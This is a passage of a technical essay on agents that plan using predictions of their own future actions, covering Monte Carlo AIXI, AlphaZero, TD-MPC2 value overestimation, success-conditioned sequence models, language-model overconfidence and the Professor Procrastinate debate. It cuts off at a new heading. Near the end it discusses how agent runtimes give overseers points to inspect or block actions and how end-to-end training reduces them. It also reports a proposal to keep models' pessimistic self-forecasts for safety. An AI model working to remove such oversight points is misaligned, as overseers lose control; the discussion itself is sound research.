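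### Random and learned rollouts in Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a working agent modelled on AIXI. It learns to predict its environment by context tree weighting, a method that averages the forecasts of many possible trees of recent events. It plans by tree search, recording simulated moves and steering later simulations towards those that scored well. It simulates uniformly random moves only beyond the recorded part of the search tree.

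They compared this agent with a plain rollout planner that had the same kind of learned model, the same number of simulations and the same random stand-in, but chose every imagined move after the first at random. The two scored the same or nearly so on seven of eight small test problems. On the eighth, called Extended Tiger, tree search averaged a gain of 3.97 points per turn and the rollout planner averaged a loss of 0.97.

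The rules may explain this result. In the ordinary Tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85 per cent of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100. The rollout planner does well here (1.11 against 1.12 for tree search) because opening a door is a first move, so the planner counts the reward for choosing the right one.

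In Extended Tiger the gold is worth 30 points, and the agent starts in a chair. It can learn where the tiger is only while seated, and it has to stand before it can open a door. When the planner evaluates standing, it assumes that a random policy will then choose the door. A random door is worth $(30 - 100)/2 = -35$ points on average, even if the agent knows exactly where the tiger is. Standing therefore looks very bad to the planner, and its score is close to the −1 per turn that it would get by sitting and listening forever.

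Veness and colleagues also tried drawing the rollout moves from a learned predictor instead of the uniform distribution. They trained the predictor, again based on context tree weighting, on the actions that the tree search chose as the agent ran. The agent's imagined later moves thus came from a learned self-model.

One example is the cheese maze, in which a mouse loses 1 point for a step and 10 for hitting a wall, and gains 10 for finding the cheese. All but one of the eleven cells have walls on at least two sides. A mouse that moves at random in such a cell hits a wall at least half the time and typically loses an average of 5.5 points or more per move, so the scores of random rollouts mostly reflect collisions that an experienced mouse would avoid.

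The learned rollouts clearly improved the agent's performance in the maze, and Veness and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other problems they tried. But they call the experiments preliminary and give the maze result only as a learning curve, so it is weak evidence of how much a more accurate self-model helps a planner, though good evidence that it can help.

### AlphaZero and the catching-up of imagined moves

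AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improves mainly through this kind of learning. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the probabilities to decide which continuations to examine, and the estimates to score the positions where it stops searching.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays those moves in games against itself, then trains the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games, so the next search starts from better guesses. Catt and colleagues say that AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, which also learns its world model, in a way predict their own policy improvements.

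The program trains $\rho$ to imitate $\pi$, then plans again with the new $\rho$. With exact values, no round can make the planner worse. In a task with a fixed number of turns, the last turn is optimal after one round, the last two after two rounds, and so on. Once $\rho$ and $\pi$ agree everywhere, the forecast matches how well the planner will actually do on average. The original ThermodynamicBot became more reckless when it took its own behaviour as its new starting distribution, but this loop avoids that error because $Q^\rho$ averages over chance outcomes instead of giving extra weight to lucky ones.

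On the ten-step path, a planner that can turn back for 1 point at first goes on only if it is at the sixth junction or later. From the sixth, one correct step followed by four random ones is worth 100/81 points on average, just over 1. After a round of training, the stand-in also goes on from the sixth junction, so the planner now goes on from the fifth. If the planner turns back whenever the two options tie, it starts going on one junction earlier each round, and in the sixth round it walks the whole path.

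But this works only if the training covers every junction. An agent that always starts at the first junction turns back at once, so it never produces an example of how well it plays at the sixth. A planner that searches further ahead, considering all sequences of six steps and leaving only the last four to chance, enters the path on its first attempt. Catt and colleagues note that training a policy on its own search results has been very successful in practice, but that there is little theory about when it leads to the best policy.

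### Selecting the overrated action

The improvement result takes the values as exact. Real planners estimate them, and choosing the highest estimate tends to choose an error.

Suppose there are ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every estimate is right on average. The planner picks the highest, however, and the average of the highest of ten is

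$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $x$. The planner expects 1.54 points and gets 0. With a hundred actions it would expect about 2.5. The excess grows in proportion to the size of the errors, and it shrinks when one action is so much better than the rest that errors hardly ever change the choice.

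The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If $\hat{Q}$ is an estimate with zero average error and $\hat{a}$ is the action with the highest estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(\hat{a})] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[Q(\hat{a})]$$

The excess can accumulate when an agent learns values by bootstrapping, that is, by estimating the value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one. If every situation offers ten worthless actions with fresh errors of this size, and the agent discounts each later turn by a further 1 per cent, the estimates settle at $1.54/(1 - 0.99)$, or 154 points.

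Experience normally limits overestimation. An agent that overrates an action takes it, gets a worse result than it expected and lowers its estimate. This correction only works if the agent takes the actions its estimates favour, and a planner that uses a separate stand-in for its later moves may not.

### TD-MPC2 and values that come out too high

TD-MPC2, a method by Hansen, Su and Wang, controls simulated robots with continuous actions such as joint movements. At each step it samples 512 action sequences, each three steps long, and predicts their rewards with a learned world model. Because the sequences are so short, it adds the estimated value of the state where each one ends. It refines the sampling over six rounds, executes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again.

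That estimate is for a separate neural network policy, which TD-MPC2 trains to choose actions with high estimated value. The planner evaluates plans as if this policy chose every action after the third step. But the planner also chooses the robot's actions during training, so the robot rarely carries out actions chosen by the policy.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the network policy with the planner. When a simple simulated walker had to run, the policy did about as well as the planner. For a humanoid and a dog, which have many more joints, the planner performed well and the policy made little progress. The improvement result alone implies that the values of such a weak policy should be too low for the planner.

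In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the value estimates were far too high, even for the weak network policy. They ran that policy by itself for 100 episodes and compared its average return with the estimate. The estimate was 15 per cent too high for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, it was 746 per cent too high in a sliding task and 2,159 per cent too high in running. The planner usually does better than the network policy, so these percentages exaggerate how far the estimates exceed the whole agent's return.

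Any method that learns this way is expected to overrate some actions, and TD-MPC2 has a safeguard. When it computes a training target, it picks two of its five value networks at random and uses the lower estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of the mismatch between planner and policy. The network policy drifts towards actions that the value networks overrate, and the planner, which looks three steps ahead, avoids many of them. The robot never tries the actions the planner avoids, so their estimates stay wrong. Those estimates still enter the training targets because TD-MPC2 computes each target using the action the network policy would take next.

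Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small world with two end states, one of which the agent overrates. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the good end state and collects 10 points, so it never discovers its mistake about the other. Starting on the right, it relies on the wrong estimate and goes to the worse end state. An agent that simply followed its value estimates would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

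A longer search did not remove the problem. In the humanoid running task, the error with one-step planning grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With three-step planning, it rose faster at first, then slowed.

### Bringing the policy back to the planner

Lin and colleagues keep the planner as it is and change how the network policy learns. Their training objective still rewards actions with high estimated value, but also rewards actions the planner was likely to choose in the same situation. Training then uses fewer value estimates for untried actions. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks. Across the locomotion tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests with the 61-dimensional humanoid, the average return was more than twice that of TD-MPC2.

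One variant drops the value term and trains the policy only to copy the planner. It did nearly as well on the two tasks tested, so most of the benefit seems to come from staying close to what the planner does, at least in tasks like these.

Wang and colleagues used imitation from the start. Their method, BMPC, trains the network policy to match the planner's action distribution and learns values for that policy, much as AlphaZero does. The planner improves as the policy does, so its old plans go out of date. Earlier methods of this kind recomputed the plans for at least 99 per cent of their training samples, whereas BMPC recomputes 0.8 per cent and stores the results for later use. This makes imitation computationally practical, but the policy learns partly from plans that the current planner would no longer make.

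*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, September 2026) compares these methods with two newer ones. BOOM, from 2025, gives more weight to imitating planner actions with high estimated value. PL-MPC, the paper's own method, builds on TD-M(PC)² with three further changes. It uses more observed rewards to train the value networks, gives more weight to copying actions from episodes that went well, and lowers the value of a final state when the value networks disagree about it.

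| HumanoidBench task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 928 | 922 | 911 |
| Run | 196 | 358 | 596 | 852 | 658 |
| Sit (hard) | 744 | 576 | 740 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 331 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 | 104 | 102 | 98 | 387 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 362 | 527 | 667 | 674 | 702 |

The scores are average returns. The TD-MPC2 scores come from published runs of two million steps and the others from runs of three million, so the comparison somewhat favours the newer methods. Even with that advantage, TD-M(PC)²'s average is only 86 per cent higher than TD-MPC2's. Still, every method that ties the policy to the planner has a much higher average than TD-MPC2, and the extra training is unlikely to explain a gain as large as the one in running. Imitation does not improve results on every task, as BMPC's scores in walking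 and sitting show.

The gains of PL-MPC are less certain. It scored below TD-M(PC)² on five of the thirteen tasks. It gained most in the hurdle and hard balance tasks, where it succeeded in 19 per cent of episodes on average over three training runs. Nearly all of those successes came from one run in each task, which succeeded in 58 per cent of episodes in hurdle and 51 per cent in hard balance.

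Of its three changes, the penalty for disagreement most directly addresses overrated actions. Five networks trained on plenty of evidence about a state should give similar values, while a value that is high by accident is likely to be high in only some of them. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed the penalty, the average score fell from 466 to 296 in the hurdle task and from 387 to 206 in the balance task. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, and they can disagree about an unfamiliar action that is good. Lin and colleagues advise against methods that lower the values of untried actions where exploration matters, because a planner that relies only on familiar values is unlikely to try anything new.

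## Sequence models conditioned on success

BMPC and its relatives train a network to imitate a planner that searches. A designer can also turn a predictor into an agent without search. The designer collects records of how other agents behaved, starts each record with a marker for success or failure, and trains a sequence model to predict what comes next. To get an action, the designer sets the marker to success, enters the history so far, and takes the action the model predicts. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) does this with a target score instead of a marker.

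Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, sums up the rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". He finds the same rule in language model training, where developers have a model write many answers and then train it on the ones that pass a check.

The result is a joint model, since it predicts actions as well as observations. But it predicts the actions of the agents in the records, and an agent that copies only their successes will behave differently. The action distribution still comes from outside, as it did for ThermodynamicBot, but now from data.

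### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use a three-round game to show what can go wrong. In each round the player lays a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later cards are, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Players who open with a diamond win only one time in four, because they still need two more diamonds. By Bayes' rule, the share of winners who opened with a diamond is

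$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

The model therefore opens with a diamond, the best card, only a third of the time, which is less often than the random players do. Yet it would win every game it opened that way, because it would copy the winners who opened with a diamond, all of whom went on to lay two more. It chooses this opening too rarely because most players who tried it made mistakes later, and a larger model or more records of the same players would not change that.

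Suppose we now let the model play and retrain it on the games it wins. A diamond opening now always wins and a heart opening still wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart at the opening | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Model conditioned on success | 1:2 | 66.7% |
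| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83.3% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

The first step makes the opening worse, but the chance of winning still rises because the model plays the later cards much better than the random players. A planner using random rollouts would do worse than the conditioned model. It would compare a one in four chance of winning with a one in two chance, open with a heart every time, and win half its games.

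### Incoherence and the convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues call this problem predictor-policy incoherence. An agent built from a predictor chooses as if a different, usually weaker, policy will make its later choices. To define it formally, let $R = 1$ stand for success, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the operation that conditions a policy on success in each state $s$:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = p_\pi(a \mid s, R = 1) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{p_\pi(R = 1 \mid s, a)}{p_\pi(R = 1 \mid s)}$$

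The incoherence of $\pi$ is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditioned policy and the original:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

It is zero when conditioning on success changes nothing. In the card game, the sum has to skip positions from which nobody can win, because conditioning on a win is undefined there. For the random players, the sum is about 2.08 bits, nearly all of it from the second and third cards. After the first conditioning, the later cards contribute nothing, but the opening's contribution rises slightly, from 0.082 to 0.085 bits, before it starts to fall. Incoherence at a particular decision can therefore increase while the agent improves.

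Zero incoherence does not guarantee good play either. An agent that always opens with a heart, but would follow a diamond with two more if it ever laid one, has zero incoherence and wins half its games. The convergence theorem therefore requires the first policy to have full support, meaning it gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states, actions and turns and a fixed starting state. The reward is either success or failure, and its probability depends only on the last state and action. Under these conditions, repeated application of $\mathcal{G}$ to a policy with full support converges to an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

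$$\lim_{k \to \infty} D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) = 0, \qquad \pi_k = \mathcal{G}^k(\pi_0)$$

The paper's appendix has the divergence in the opposite order. That can't be right, because the reversed divergence is infinite as long as $\pi_k$ gives any probability to an action that $\pi^*$ rules out.

With a single decision, the proof is short. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and then rescales, so after $k$ rounds

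$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,p(R = 1 \mid a)^k$$

and the actions with the highest chance of success crowd out the rest. With several decisions, the last one converges first, since nothing comes after it. The decision before it then faces chances of success that approach fixed values, and so on back to the start.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove a more general result that also covers tasks with no fixed length and rewards along the way. They drop the full-support requirement and show that the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. They note that Štrupl and colleagues proved convergence in 2022 for an equivalent method called reward-weighted regression.

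Repeated conditioning converges more slowly when the actions have closer probabilities of success. In Russo's example, two slot-machine arms succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks at random succeeds half the time, and one round of conditioning raises this to 0.50005, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain. The player needs 230 rounds to reach the point of picking the better arm 99 per cent of the time. For discounted problems, where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds by a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining shortfall, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. This bound is for the worst case, but standard methods that compute values explicitly need only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds.

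When the difference is large, a few rounds of retraining are enough. Suppose random players toss a coin at the start of the ten-step path to decide whether to enter. Those who reach the end always win a prize, and those who turn back win it one time in a hundred. Among the winners, the odds of having entered are about 1 to 590. A model conditioned on winning plays all ten steps correctly if it enters, so each retraining multiplies those odds by 100. They rise to 1 to 5.9 after the first retraining and 17 to 1 after the second.

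These calculations use exact probabilities, but real training uses samples. Only about one random player in 118,000 enters the path and reaches the end, so a set of 10,000 records probably contains no such player. A model trained on records with no wins from entering the path may never enter it.

Russo proves that a single round of exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success. When it fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged, which a developer can detect by comparing the new policy with the old one before deploying it.

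### Hidden knowledge and the model's own actions

Incoherence is a confusion about who will make the later choices, while auto-suggestive delusion, the error in the prize-and-frog example, is a confusion about what information the agent has. Douglas and colleagues describe an expert trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. A model that learns only from records of the trades and profits lacks that information when it trades, so it profits half the time but still predicts a profit with certainty.

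In a longer task, the agent's own earlier actions can lead it into a bad habit. Ortega and colleagues built a model of a noisy expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 per cent of the time. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and pulls each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The model imitates the expert without being told which arm is best.

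Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other given arm, should then fall by a factor of three. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, and the model assigns a higher probability to arm 3 being best after the failure than before it.

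Ortega and colleagues ran this model three times, for twenty rounds each. In one run it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, in another it settled mostly on arm 2, and in the third it settled on the best arm. They then applied their remedy from the prize-and-frog example, treating the model's actions as interventions so that only the payouts changed its beliefs. In all three runs with this rule, the model tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the results differ.

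The remedy requires the model to track who produced each symbol. In a conversation, a word is evidence about what the user knows only if it came from the user rather than the model. Ortega and colleagues point out that a history of three binary symbols can take 8 forms, or 64 if each symbol is also marked as observed or self-generated.

They propose to train for this with "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts the expert's next action and then samples its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the right action, and training raises the probability of that action. The history continues from the action the model took, so the model never learns to treat its own actions as the expert's.

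This requires an expert who is available to consult, and recorded demonstrations can't replace one. If the model samples a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer applies. Using another record that begins with the model's action doesn't fix this, because the hidden fact may have been different in that record. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open and say that more data alone won't solve it.

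Douglas and colleagues remove the need for an expert by retraining the model on the results of its own actions. If the simulated trader makes its own trades and the records include the losses, a model retrained on those records learns that buying is profitable half the time. The hidden fact and the action are independent in the new data, so there is no false connection to learn. The trader still can't predict which way the stock will go, but it no longer predicts a guaranteed profit.

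Retraining a model on its own output can correct a delusion or entrench it, depending on whether the recorded outcomes are real. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text ends up in its training data with no feedback to check it, training will only confirm the model's delusions.

### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested the cure for delusion on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when the switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed digits from them but had to guess the other five.

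An expert always flips the last switches correctly, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open once they were flipped. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of an open lock and the true chance. Before retraining it was 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, which is the divergence when the predicted chance is 1 and the true chance is one in four. They then trained the model on its own recorded attempts, with failed attempts labelled as failures, and the divergence fell to 0.177.

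Retraining corrected the model's forecast of success but hardly improved its performance at the task. The share of codes it found rose from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained from scratch on random play found 0.05 per cent, so the model learned most of what it could do from the experts.

The test of incoherence used tic-tac-toe. The first training set contained all 255,168 possible games, most of which include many bad moves. Douglas and colleagues conditioned the model on winning, let it play 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, and trained it on those games. They did this twice, and repeated the experiment four times. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

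| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round. The model got better at moving second although it always moved first in the retraining games. Measured incoherence fell in the first round and rose in the second, and for the player moving first it ended slightly above where it began. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it means the experiment can't show that the better scores came from lower incoherence. The scores may have improved because the model had more practice against this kind of opponent.

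Both models were tiny. The tic-tac-toe model had 2.68 million parameters, and the padlock model had about 5 million, judging by its layer sizes. Douglas and colleagues present the experiments as simple demonstrations and name full-scale language models as a next step.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Success can also come from luck, and a model conditioned on success may copy a bad bet that happened to win, as ThermodynamicBot did when it gambled. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) measured this in Decision Transformers. In its simplest test, one of three actions always gives 1 point and the other two are gambles that lose points on average. One of the gambles gives 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. In data from random play, a third of the episodes that earned 1 point came from this gamble, so a model conditioned on earning 1 point takes the gamble a third of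 the time and averages −0.17.

Paster and colleagues got an average of at most −0.02 from a Decision Transformer on this test, while a method that estimates the value of each action scored the full 1 point. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of the time at best. Increasing the data from 250,000 frames to 5 million did not help.

They proved that, given unlimited data, a model of this kind achieves a goal consistently if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the world's responses unchanged. The goal "behave in a way that earns 1 point on average" meets this condition, but "earn 1 point" does not, because conditioning on it selects the episodes in which the gamble paid off.

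Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts episodes into groups and replaces each episode's score with its group's average, which the model conditions on. It penalises any grouping that helps predict how the world's chance events turned out. ESPER earned the full point in the gambling test and won 81 per cent of games of 2048. It has to learn a model of the world, and Paster and colleagues say its training can be sensitive to the settings.

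This problem is compatible with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the chance of success, because success is not the same as a high average score. In the earlier choice between a guaranteed point and a one-in-ten chance of 2 points, a model conditioned on scoring 2 points always gambles. Gambling maximises its chance of scoring 2 points, so retraining on the same criterion would keep it gambling.

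Russo describes a labelling that avoids this by scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and counting each episode as a success with a probability equal to its score. The safe action succeeds half the time and the gamble one time in ten, so the model conditioned on success chooses the safe action five times out of six. Each retraining multiplies the odds of choosing it by five.

Developers often count every score above some threshold as a success. Russo shows that this can speed up learning or ruin it. In his example, one slot-machine arm reliably scores around 0.9, and 99 erratic arms average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Under the distributions he gives, the reliable arm exceeds 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a typical erratic arm, so a threshold of 0.8 distinguishes it well from the others. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures are 1.5 and 6.4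 per cent, and the model learns to prefer the erratic arms.

### What language models predict about themselves

A language model that only writes text can't mistake luck for the effect of its choices, because each word it chooses is added directly to the text. Russo points out that imitating successful outputs then leads to the same situations in which those outputs succeeded. Chance again affects the results when the model uses tools or talks to people.

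Russo also connects repeated conditioning to reinforcement learning. If the model takes one small training step towards its successes and then generates new ones, the procedure is the same as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from the size of the step. Developers who reward language models for correct answers are therefore already applying something close to the repair in the card game. But Russo's results concern exact conditioning and do not establish how much of the mismatch training removes in a large neural network.

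Studies of models' stated forecasts find that today's models overestimate how well they will do. If incoherence were their main problem, they should underestimate it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell likelier successes from less likely ones better than chance. Several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor decisions came from the overconfidence. Some models became less confident after seeing their own failures, and their decisions improved.

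Models can still be overconfident when asked about a task after attempting it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model predicted success 77 per cent of the time on tasks it had just attempted, when its true success rate was 22 per cent. Adversarial prompting reduced such gaps but did not eliminate them.

Delusion would make a model more confident as a task goes on, because the model would treat its own steps as those of someone who knew what they were doing. But overconfidence has other possible causes, such as training that rewards confident answers. Incoherence would appear in the expectations implicit in a model's choices, which may differ from the forecasts it states. These studies therefore show no sign of incoherence but do not rule it out.

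*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models draw conclusions from their own past actions. It describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes once its history contains mistakes of its own. We would expect this from a predictor trained on text by many authors, because a text full of errors usually comes from someone who will make more. The model then infers from its own mistakes that it is a careless author, and imitates one. Keeping only the most recent turns in view reduced the effect, while prompting the model to check its own work did not fully remove it.

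*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It reports that the effect did not depend on size and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. This agrees with the claim that scale alone doesn't fix such errors, but it doesn't establish that retraining on successes does, because reasoning also lets a model work out each answer afresh.

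*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that earlier tests could not separate the effect of the recorded error from the effect of the damage, because they inserted errors into a history with no environment behind it. It finds that removing mistakes from an agent's history hurts when the damage remains. For example, an agent that has deleted the wrong file needs to know that it did so, even if the reminder makes it more error-prone.

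### The program around the predictor

A language model only produces text, which other software must turn into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that most current agents consist of a predictive core joined to an engineered runtime. The core writes plans and requests to use tools. The runtime determines which tools are available, carries out the requests, stores the memory, and controls when to retry or stop. The paper calls the boundary between the core and the runtime the Cartesian cut. It lies within the agent's control system, whereas the boundary in the Cartesian assumption lies between the agent and the world.

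The paper contrasts this arrangement with brains, in which prediction evolved to serve control and the consequences of actions constantly correct the predictions. A core trained mainly on records of human activity may describe a task fluently but have a poor model of what it can do with its tools. The paper also stresses that small changes to the runtime, such as a different prompt format, can change an agent's behaviour considerably.

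This complicates the repair by retraining, because the core and the runtime together determine the policy that acts in the world. If a developer retrains the core on its successes under one runtime and then changes the rule for retries, the core's predictions of its later actions may be wrong again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* makes an argument about design and reports no experiments, so the size of this effect is still an open question.

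The paper describes two ways to move away from the current design. Developers can keep the core as an adviser and leave all action to people, or they can train the system end to end so that it learns when to stop, retry or ask for information. According to the paper, developers will probably move towards the second, because reinforcement learning on tool use already moves decisions from the runtime into the core. Such agents should be better at predicting what their actions will achieve, but outsiders will have fewer places to inspect or block them.

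Douglas and colleagues raise the possibility of leaving the errors in place for safety. A model that predicts it will carry out a long plan incorrectly is less likely to start one, and developers could choose training data to preserve this effect for dangerous tasks. But ordinary training on successful outcomes would tend to remove it. In the card game, three rounds of such training raised the chance of the bold opening from 1/3 to 4/5.

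## Professor Procrastinate: planning on what one will do or on what one could do

The rollout planner turned back at the start of the ten-step path because it wrongly predicted that it would blunder later. An agent can also be right to predict that it will fail. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) imagine a Professor Procrastinate who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and able to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never write the review. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to accept.

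Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10 points. Accepting and not writing it costs 5, because the editor stops looking for anyone else. Declining is worth 3, because a less suitable reviewer takes over. If $p$ is the probability that he writes the review once he has accepted, accepting is worth

$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5$$

This exceeds 3 only if $p$ is greater than 8/15, or about 53 per cent. A professor who finishes one in five of the reviews he takes on can expect −2 points from accepting, so on this calculation he should decline.

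The calculation treats his later conduct as something to forecast, like the weather, even though he can decide whether to write the review.

### Actualism and possibilism

Actualists think that what an agent ought to do now depends on what she would do later, while possibilists think it depends only on what she could do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the case to Holly Smith, who wrote in 1978 about a professor and a graduate student's paper. An actualist compares what would happen if the professor accepted with what would happen if he declined, and concludes that he ought to decline. A possibilist looks for the best course open to the professor over the rest of his life and concludes that he ought to take its first step, which is to accept.

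In the notation used for rollouts, the actualist's value for accepting is $Q^\rho(h, \text{accept})$, where $\rho$ is the policy the professor will follow. The possibilist replaces $\rho$ with the best available policy. For simplicity, most writers assume a definite fact about what the professor would do, so that $p$ is either 0 or 1. *Probabilism* offers a solution for agents whose future choices are still open.

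The main argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice can lead to disaster. Suppose that the professor would lose 1,000 points instead of 5 for breaking a promise to review. Accepting would then be worth the risk only if he were more than 99.3 per cent sure that he would write the review. A possibilist still holds that he ought to accept, even if he is certain not to write it, because accepting and writing remains the best thing he can do.

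Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. They can also say that a friend who knows him well gives the best advice available by telling him to decline, even though he ought to accept and write. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

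Christopher Woodard supports this point with a case in which nobody else's interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying, and if she bought a ticket she would not board the plane. That surely seems relevant to whether she should buy one. Michael Zimmerman answers that Smith can control whether she boards, so she ought to buy the ticket and fly. His answer is consistent, but many people will find it strange to give this advice to someone who would waste her money by not boarding.

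Possibilists argue from the fact that nothing prevents the professor from writing, so if he accepts and then fails to write, he does so freely. Actualism would require a diligent colleague to accept the same invitation but excuse the professor because of his own laziness, which means an agent could shed obligations by becoming less reliable.

Possibilism also fits better with the logic of obligation. If someone ought to do two things together, it seems he ought to do each of them. Simple actualism implies that the professor ought to accept and write, since no alternative to that combination is worth more than its 10 points. But it also implies that he ought to decline, since accepting would lead to −5, and he can't both accept and decline.

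Jackson and Pargetter accept these verdicts but deny that they make it impossible to do everything one ought. They reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that the professor ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would have no obligation to decline. This removes the contradiction for a professor who does the best he can, but it is less help to one who is still deciding and has been told both to decline and to accept.

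Both sides agree that, if the forecast is right, accepting leads to −5 points and declining to 3. A planner that cares only about its score should then decline. The dispute is about whether the professor does anything wrong by declining.

### What he can secure today

Everyone in the debate can agree that the professor is able to write the review, but "able" has more than one sense. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* counts an act as possible if some schedule of intentions from now on would lead the agent to perform it. The professor could intend to accept today and intend to write next month, so writing is possible in this sense. Holly Smith came to prefer a stricter test, which is whether he would write next month if he wanted to today. She argued that it is pointless to prescribe a course of action that the agent can't bring about by anything he wants or intends now.

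Douglas Portmore's securitism, a view between actualism and possibilism, relies on a test of this second kind. On this view, the professor's options are the courses of action he can secure through his present intentions and other attitudes, and he ought to begin the best of them. His present laziness is no excuse, because he can do something about it now, and his future laziness counts as fixed only if no resolution he could make today would overcome it.

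| If the professor accepted | Possibilism | Securitism | Simple actualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would write | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| He would write only if he made a firm resolution today, which he won't make | Accept | Accept | Decline |
| He would not write, whatever he resolved today | Accept | Decline | Decline |

Securitism avoids possibilism's disasters because it never counts on conduct the agent can't secure. It also gives the professor less of an excuse than actualism does, but he still escapes the obligation if his bad habits are strong enough. To apply securitism, he also has to know how well his resolutions last, which procrastinators often overestimate.

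### Naive and sophisticated planners

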